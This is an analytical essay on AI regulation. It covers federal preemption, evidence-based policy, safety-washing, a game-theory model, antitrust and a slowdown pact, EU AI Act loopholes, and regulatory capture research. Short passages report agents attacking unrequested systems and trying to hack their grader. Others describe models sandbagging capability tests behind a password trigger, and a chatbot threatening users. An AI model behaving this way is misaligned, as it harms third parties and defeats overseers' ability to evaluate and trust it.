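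Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have been pushing for "a federal moratorium barring states from enforcing their own laws". The House of Representatives passed a ten-year version in May 2025. Supporters defended it as necessary to beat China. It failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that she objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal protections.

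Blackburn's objection is hard to answer. Inconsistency among state laws is a reason to replace them with a federal law, but the moratorium would have removed them without a replacement. Companies that want consistency should be willing to accept a federal law as strict as the state laws it replaces.

Teachout also sees an advantage in having many enforcers, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still act if companies capture the federal regulator. One national rule is cheaper to follow, but it leaves less protection if the national regulator fails.

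### Evidence must come first

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. For example, if a model gives a would-be poisoner only the information a search engine would, its marginal risk is low. Casado thought discussion of these risks still rested largely on hypotheticals. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 likewise wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Newsom called in his veto message for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

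The demand for more evidence before regulating is reasonable, since a rule aimed at the wrong danger costs money and gives false reassurance. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they worry that the existing evidence is biased and that waiting for more before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it.

Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can easily tell when a model insults an ethnic group, but subtle bias in how it describes people is harder to detect. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before the one that destroyed it.

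Money is another source of bias. Casper and colleagues point out that much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics with ties to them. They compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which funded efforts to cast doubt on the harm they caused and then called for more research. They print three unlabelled quotations that urge caution about regulating: one from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter opposing SB 1047. The resemblance is striking, but it does not prove that the letter was wrong, because people also ask for more evidence when a danger really is uncertain.

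Casper and colleagues' most specific criticism concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching policies. Five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not name them. Readers should have had this information, though it does not settle whether the argument is right. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single camp.

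One proposal for regulating AI while evidence is scarce is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what companies may do with AI, such as selling a certain product. Process rules require companies to follow certain procedures, such as registering a model, assessing its risks or reporting accidents. On this view, a lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Companies have little incentive to produce it voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers they discover, since a plaintiff could use the document in court.

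Casper and colleagues expect companies to object that process rules are burdensome. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that these rules will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information the rules produce persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

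Premature rules can do harm even when they require only paperwork. Dickinson's warnings about outdated rules and entrenched incumbents apply to process rules too. The EU's compute threshold, for example, quickly became outdated. A law can also require a poor test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do not show how a model will behave after release. If so, a law that relies on them could certify dangerous models as safe. Incident-reporting rules avoid this problem because they do not depend on predicting a model's behaviour.

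There is also more evidence of loss of control now than in 2024. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents do not show how likely a catastrophe is, but opponents of regulation can no longer say that loss of control is purely hypothetical.

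### Safety work as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge study how companies use safety and privacy technology to influence the law. They distinguish technology that helps a company avoid an existing law from technology that helps it secure a more favourable one. The distinction comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing software that made copyright hard to enforce.

Encryption and synthetic data can help companies avoid legal obligations. A messaging service that encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them also avoids the burden of handing them to the police. Synthetic data is made to imitate real records, and a company can argue that privacy laws do not cover it because it does not describe real people. Google told the EU that privacy-protecting technology would make it difficult to demonstrate compliance with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements.

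Companies can use tests of AI models to argue against binding rules. In their safety frameworks, they promise to add protections if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough for this. When governments propose binding rules, however, companies emphasise how immature the tests are. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent". In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic said this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund more research on testing, which makes their voluntary frameworks look more credible and keeps attention on improving the science instead of on passing a law.

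Companies can consistently hold both views, because a company can revise its own policy in a week if a test turns out to be poor, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. The position is harder to defend when a company offers its framework as a reason to have no law at all.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the technology fails to protect people, or that companies adopt it only to escape regulation. Encryption protects users whatever a company's motives for adopting it. Yew and Judge's evidence is mainly public statements and legal analysis, which can show how a safety measure might weaken oversight but not how often companies adopt one for that reason.

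### Regulate uses, not the technology

The same model can power a medical chatbot and a spell-checker, but only the chatbot is likely to misdiagnose a patient, so it seems sensible to regulate medical uses rather than the model itself. This fits Casado's and Dickinson's preference for existing law, much of which covers conduct such as fraud or malpractice whatever tool a person uses.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this approach can make products less safe. Their model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The game runs in this order:

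1. The regulator announces the minimum levels.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build in.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or abandons the project.
5. The product earns revenue, which the two companies share.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call the level that the developer builds *a* and the level of the finished product *b*. If the companies split the revenue equally and the other quantities are set to 1, their profits are:

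- Developer: *b*/2 − *a*²
- Specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Safer products earn more, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Without regulation, the developer builds in 0.25 units of safety. The specialist adds another 0.25, regardless of how much the developer has built in, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer no longer has to build in any safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell the product. The specialist can still make a tiny profit, so it goes ahead. The developer loses almost no revenue and saves its entire safety cost. The finished product is slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule.

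| Rule | Developer builds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A lower requirement can do more damage. With a requirement of 0.38, final safety is almost a quarter lower than with no rule. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect because the developer earns more by building safety in as before.

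The last row shows how stronger rules on both companies can help everyone. Both would earn more if each invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do so. The specialist moves last and would be tempted to do less than it promised. Regulation makes the promise believable, which may be why some companies ask to be regulated.

The result depends on several assumptions. The rule must require less than the companies would have done anyway; Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule at or above that level cannot backfire in this way. Both companies must share the revenue, penalties must be strict enough that nobody breaks the rule, and customers must pay more for safety. The proof also assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment, though Laufer and colleagues expect it to extend to steeper cost curves.

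The most doubtful assumption is that the specialist can add whatever safety the developer left out. A hospital software company can check a chatbot's medical advice, but it may be unable to remove information about making weapons from the underlying AI model. That is a separate reason to regulate developers. The theoretical model shows that regulating uses alone is not automatically the cautious choice, but it contains no data about real companies, so it does not show that any existing rule has backfired.

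### Safety requires cooperation that antitrust law forbids

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to its rivals, so he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits. He wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, which could include an agreement to improve products more slowly.

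Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down, but soon said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Europe had nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver.

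On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. They want an injunction and triple damages. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged agreement as a potential harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Asking for permission can therefore be used against companies. But a court could decide that executives supporting the same idea in public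 did not amount to an agreement.

Critics doubt that the companies need special treatment. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

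Existing antitrust law may already permit some cooperation on safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors weigh whether the law already allows such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw is easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to improve competing products.

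The government could also set the pace itself with a law that limited every company, so that the companies would not need to agree among themselves. According to the complaint, no agency has required them to slow down. The problem Amodei describes is real, but it is a better argument for binding rules than for an exemption from them.

Teachout sees the waiver as part of a pattern. AI companies have asked for immunity from antitrust law, a new regulator that deals only with AI, and a ban on enforcing state laws. She argues that all three would free them from ordinary law. She attributes these requests partly to the industry's culture, because it grew out of an internet business that Congress had protected from many lawsuits since the 1990s, and its experts know more about forecasting than about law. She also sees a financial motive, since immunity could be worth trillions of dollars and companies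 can control a new regulator more easily than old ones.

She would strengthen ordinary liability and add safety laws on top. Investors avoid products that could lead to ruinous lawsuits, and such lawsuits helped make cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks. Like Dickinson, she trusts general law, but she wants it much tougher. Liability is weak in the case that worries her most, though, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Teachout's pattern also includes some requests for regulation. A company that asks for a federal agency to license large models is not simply trying to escape control, because the agency could refuse it a licence.

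### Companies that ask for binding rules

Some companies have asked for stricter rules than governments were offering. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argued that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside companies. It would also control the pace of development and limit how far AI could be used to improve itself. The proposal goes well beyond the documentation and review in SB 1047, which Anthropic had supported only with reservations two years earlier.

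Amodei says that faster progress and the OpenAI incident changed his mind about the pace of AI development. Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on everyone's progress could help the leader stay ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to relying on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors are backed by government penalties.

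A company risks little by calling for regulation in general. Its position on a particular bill is better evidence of its views, especially when the bill is close to passing and would impose costs on the company. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 therefore counts for more than Altman's earlier testimony that regulation was essential.

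## Legal analysis: keeping to the letter of the EU AI Act

Duties in the EU AI Act depend on definitions, so a company that loses the argument over the law can still avoid a duty by falling just outside a definition. Yew and colleagues searched the Act for opportunities for avoision, using a method from computer security in which "red teams" attack a system so that its owners can fix the weaknesses. Their examples are hypotheses about what companies might do.

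### Three tests for avoision

Conduct belongs in their taxonomy if it passes three tests:

1. It complies with the letter of the Act.
2. It runs against the Act's intent.
3. It is economically rational, meaning that the company gains something compared with complying, such as lower costs.

Intent is the hardest of these to establish because the Act has several aims. Lawmakers wanted to promote innovation, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep competition fair between large and small companies. A company that classes its work as research can plausibly say it promotes innovation, even if critics think it puts people's rights at risk.

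Legality is also uncertain, because no court had interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote. Conduct that looked like avoision could prove to be a breach if a judge reads a definition broadly, or ordinary avoidance if the judge decides that lawmakers meant to leave the gap.

### What a breach would cost

The economic test compares what a company saves with what it risks. A high estimate of the cost of bringing a system into compliance is €400,000. Another estimate puts the extra cost at up to 17% of development costs.

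Under Chapter XII of the Act, the 7% fines apply only to prohibited practices. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is therefore €300 million.

Suppose this company ignores the duties for one system and saves €400,000. If *p* is the chance that the authorities catch it and impose the maximum fine, its expected fine is *p* × €300 million. Breaking the law costs more than complying when:

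*p* > €400,000 / €300,000,000 = 1/750

So if the authorities punish more than one breach in 750 with the maximum fine, complying is cheaper. But €300 million is only a ceiling. In setting a fine, authorities must consider the gravity of the breach, whether it was intentional, how far the company cooperated and how much it gained. Smaller fines have to be more frequent to have the same effect:

| Typical fine | Share of breaches punished at which complying becomes cheaper |
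|---|---|
| €300 million | 0.13% (1 in 750) |
| €30 million | 1.3% (1 in 75) |
| €3 million | 13% (1 in 7.5) |

For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A small company with €10 million in turnover could be fined at most €300,000. If compliance really cost it €400,000, the fine would be cheaper even if the company were sure to receive it, although authorities can also take a product off the market.

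Avoision still carries the risk of a fine, because if a court rejects the company's reading of the law, the conduct was a breach and the same maximum fine applies. A large company therefore has to be very sure of its lawyers' reading, or expect a small fine for an honest mistake. It is unlikely to take much risk for €400,000, which is 0.004% of its turnover. Its stronger motives may be to avoid a delayed launch, a disclosure or a limit on what the product can do, none of which are included in the example.

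### Scope: staying outside the Act

Actors save the most by avoiding the Act altogether. One way is to argue that a product is not an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. The definition excludes simpler traditional software and programs that only follow rules written by people.

Yew and colleagues see two gaps here. A company might argue that software which only advises a person has no real autonomy, or that a product combining AI with ordinary software is ordinary software. They call the second claim "reverse AI washing", because companies more often exaggerate how much AI they use. Neither arrangement necessarily makes anyone safer. People tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so they may pass on its mistakes.

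The argument about advice looks weak, because the Act's definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, and a recommendation is advice that someone else decides whether to follow. The argument about mixed products is stronger, since there is no clear boundary between AI and traditional software.

The AI Act's definition of AI depends on how software works rather than on what it does to people. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops had a similar weakness, because they depended on how a producer had made a crop rather than on the crop's qualities. When the EU began to regulate these crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but were not "genetically modified" in the legal sense.

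### Exemptions: research and open source

The Act exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and does not clearly exclude research by companies. The word "sole" is important because the same AI team may do research and build products, and data collected for research sometimes ends up in commercial use. A company could class a project as research while knowing that some of it would probably reach customers.

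Yew and colleagues compare this with whaling. International rules let countries kill whales for science, and Japan used the exemption to kill about 330 a year. But courts can reject such claims. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for purposes of scientific research. American patent law has a similar defence for experimental use, which several defendants tried without success to apply to work that brought in revenue.

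Some of the other research examples are less convincing, such as a company using the exemption to keep leading researchers away from startups, or publishing so little that nobody else benefits. Companies can do both without the exemption, and the Act does not require exempt researchers to publish.

The open-source exemption is a kind of bargain in which a company gets lighter duties for giving the public something useful. "Open-washing" means claiming the lighter duties while giving little, for example by withholding documentation or attaching a restrictive licence. The Act leaves room for this because it does not define a free and open-source licence precisely. A company could also release a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run.

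The exemption does not, however, cover high-risk systems. To qualify for it, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. A developer that withholds these violates the letter of the law as well as its spirit.

### Categories: qualifying for lighter duties

A company that cannot escape the Act may still be able to move into a less regulated category. Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 to qualify as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less strict for light trucks than for passenger cars. Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on the type of product, its level of risk and the company's role.

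The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties for high-risk systems than for even the riskiest general-purpose models, and it classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk. A developer therefore has a reason to present an educational product as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. Yew and colleagues suggest this may already be happening, because companies sell schools products they describe as general-purpose. But many chatbots do have many uses, so selling one to a school does not show that the company is disguising an educational product.

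Under the EU AI Act, a system in a listed high-risk field is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that judgement. The provider must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules, kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must enter. Authorities can still ask to see the assessment.

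The same amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the main grounds for classifying AI inside a product as high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance does not count. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses that the change "may provide justification for treating certain AI systems as not being high-risk". A company that follows this advice is probably practising avoidance, not avoision, because lawmakers narrowed the category on purpose. As a safeguard, they also specified that a component still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider says it is for.

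Providers have more duties than deployers, so each company has a reason to say that another is the provider. A similar dispute arose under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives most duties to the "controller" of personal data. Microsoft argued that a school was the controller and therefore responsible for telling students how their data was used.

Under the AI Act, a customer becomes the provider of an AI system if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. The original developer then stops being the provider of that system. The developer therefore benefits from describing the intended purpose narrowly, while the customer benefits from arguing that its changes were not substantial. Critics say nobody can measure whether a change is substantial.

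The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this problem. The original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, and can now be fined for refusing. But the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider may include such a statement as a sincere warning, or to sell a product without supporting the ways customers are likely to use it.

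The Act's requirements also depend on when a system reaches the market. The European Union clarified in the same amendment that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold before then also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from redoing finished products, but it also gives them a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards, even changes that would make the systems safer.

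### Compute as a proxy for risk

The compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, is another line between categories. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but that is difficult to measure, especially before the model exists. Developers can estimate the computation before training starts, usually with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

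Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just above the threshold. The two models would be almost identical, but only the second would trigger the presumption.

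Any numerical limit has this problem at its edge, but a compute threshold has others because the same amount of compute can produce very different models. Better data and methods let small models match larger ones, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with less compute. If a developer spreads training across many devices, even the total may be hard to establish. Compute also doesn't measure a model's safeguards or who will use it. The threshold can therefore exclude a dangerous model and include a fairly harmless one.

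Measuring abilities directly would reflect risk more closely, but it would also create other opportunities for avoision. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but if high scores bring extra duties, they have a reason to choose tests on which their model does badly, or to make it underperform, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging is technically possible. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to show different levels of ability on a test depending on whether they received a password.

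Sandbagging has been compared with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only during testing. But Volkswagen broke the law, so this was evasion. A model developer that gave the European Commission false results would probably be breaking the law too. According to its *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for failing to supply requested information properly.

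A compute threshold at least gives companies and regulators a number they can both calculate. The Act treats it as a presumption, not the only test. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and that a panel of independent scientists can alert officials to a model that worries them. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged.

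### The law's defences

Moving a company's headquarters out of the EU does not exempt it from the Act. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still covers foreign providers.

The drafters also anticipated companies that would keep the AI system abroad. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page describes a European company that hires a foreign contractor for work involving high-risk AI. The contractor processes European data abroad and sends back the results, so the system never enters the EU market. "To prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", the Act should apply if the contractor intends the system's output for use in the EU.

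A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but does not itself create duties. Yew and colleagues also point out a possible gap. If a person abroad uses the AI's output to reach a decision, and only the decision is sent to Europe, the company could argue that no AI output was used there. A court would probably reject this argument if the person merely approved whatever the system produced, but the case would be harder to decide if the person exercised real judgement.

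EU courts have another defence in the doctrine of abuse of law. In Halifax, a 2006 case on value-added tax, the Court of Justice ruled that companies could not keep a tax advantage if it defeated the purpose of the rules and was the essential aim of their transactions. This resembles the test for avoision but is stricter about motive. A company that would have designed its product the same way without the AI Act might still meet all three of the taxonomy's tests, but avoidance would not have been its essential aim.

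American courts have also considered whether the location of a company's computers can put it outside a law's reach. Google was sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act over biometric data it had extracted from photographs. It argued that the Act did not apply because it processed the data on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, stressing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an internet address in the state. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law, and it does not bind European judges, but it shows that a court may give more weight to where the affected people are than to where the servers are.

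Where a company trains its model may matter more for the copyright policy that the AI Act requires, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If courts decide that it does not, a company could gain from training abroad.

The Digital Omnibus also made it harder for a company to get a different supervisor by splitting a model and the product built on it between two subsidiaries. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most AI systems built on such a model by the same company or another in its group. The Office can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and order companies to give it access to their systems.

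It can also impose daily penalties under *Article 75c*, for instance on a company that ignores an order to comply. The daily limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion. One day of delay could cost such a company more than three times the estimated cost of compliance. Because the penalties accumulate daily, a company cannot pay a single fine and keep breaking the rules. They apply only to companies and systems under the Office's own supervision, which also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

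### The limits of arguing from analogy

Yew and colleagues found few documented cases of avoision, partly because the Act was new. Many of their examples concern high-risk systems. Companies have little need to escape most of the duties for these systems before they apply, but they can already design products with the Act's definitions in mind.

Companies and governments have exploited similar gaps in other fields, but these precedents cannot show how often this happens. Successful loopholes attract attention, while companies that considered one and then complied usually leave no public record. The precedents also come from several legal systems, and some ended badly for whoever tried the tactic.

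The taxonomy leaves out lobbying and technical standard-setting, which companies can use to influence a definition before they have to follow it. It also treats the use of loopholes mainly as a problem, though its creators accept that every written law may have loopholes and that some lead to useful innovation. A compute threshold, for example, gives developers a reason to make training more efficient, which could save energy even as it weakens the rule.

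Better evidence would include court rulings, regulators' investigations and internal documents that explain why a company changed a product. Without such documents, it is hard to know whether a company redesigned a system to escape a legal duty or for a sound engineering reason.

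## Interviews and documents: how companies shape rules as they are written

A company that helps write a rule has less need to look for gaps in it later. Companies do much of this work in private meetings and unpublished drafts, so researchers have had to study it indirectly, by interviewing people close to the process, counting the sources companies cite in public submissions, and comparing lobbying papers with the laws that followed.

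### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that established companies may welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because newcomers find them harder to meet. Later scholars broadened the idea. Dickinson quotes a 2006 review by Ernesto Dal Bó, which defines capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition covers all successful lobbying, even when it stops officials from making a mistake.

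In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more narrowly. A policy counts only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers, so a good law that a company suggested is not capture. Weak rules can count, as well as the strict ones that interested Stigler. The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what is in the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named fourteen goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but there was much less agreement on the rest.

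According to work by Thomas Metcalf that Dickinson cites, three features of AI make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, the industry knows more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they don't understand the systems ask for help from people who do, and most of those people work for the companies. Refusing to consult them would probably produce worse rules.

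### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and the researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

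| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers rely on companies for money and computing |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
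| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to admired chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm promises to fund sympathetic candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies comment on the same federal guidance |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials think about and which solutions seem natural to them. A company can do this by publishing its own safety policy before lawmakers have a draft, so that the policy becomes their starting point. It can also promote a convenient measure of success. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated images as the main test of ethical AI, though it covers only a small part of the harm. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating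 the military about its own statistics. But lawmakers need technical details, and Wei and colleagues caution that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

Trade associations make it easier for companies to present their wishes as the view of a whole industry. One interviewee considered apparent industry consensus the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. Two others suspected that the largest members have the most control over what an association says. If so, the consensus may be the view of only a few firms.

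The experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Two of them independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry. He joined the French AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft. Microsoft later became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The aide's move may have helped, but a company of Microsoft's size might have had two seats anyway.

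Most of the interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of Stigler's prediction. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model might cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence.

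The counts in the table show how many experts considered each channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The experts were responding to a list the researchers had written, and an open question might have produced a different order. The sample was not random, and it left out the people who could have explained the companies' side. There was also very little American AI regulation to capture in early 2024.

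News reports offer a partial check on the experts' accounts. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture and found 249 instances. One of the two most common categories was influence over public debate and knowledge, which fits the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting. The other was violations and disputed readings of laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. Wei and colleagues would not count most of that as capture, because breaking a privacy law does not change it. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure the extent of capture. The news reports and the experts' accounts are also not independent, since the experts read the news.

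### What companies put in public comments

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before finalizing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) uses these comments to test the theory of information capture, according to which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material.

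The researchers started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They dropped comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. This left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of them, more than any other group.

The researchers measured evidence by the number and type of sources each comment cited. They used a language model to find the citations, then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They checked the model against hand-labelled documents. It found between 81% and 90% of the citation passages, and about one in five of the passages it picked out was wrong. These errors would distort the comparison only if the model made more of them with one group's comments than with another's.

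Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues controlled for length when comparing groups. They also controlled for differences between organisations and between the proposals those organisations commented on.

| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
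| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

In Tran and colleagues' model, a business comment of typical length has about four citations and a university comment of the same length has nearly ten. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as their members did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write informally and their associations make the legal case.

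These results count against information capture through public comments, and they are consistent with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. They are also awkward for companies that want regulators to wait for better evidence, since those companies cite so little evidence in their own comments. However, a citation count can understate how useful a comment is. A company may describe from direct experience how its systems behave, with no source to cite, and an official may find that more useful than a list of articles.

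The study's title comes from a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen the range of options that officials consider, and "issue advocates", who argue for one of them. Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. That classification goes beyond the data, because the researchers did not record what each citation was meant to support, and a campaign group can select its studies as carefully as a company can. They also found that self-citation was common in every sector. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of it, and 13 of those were civil society groups.

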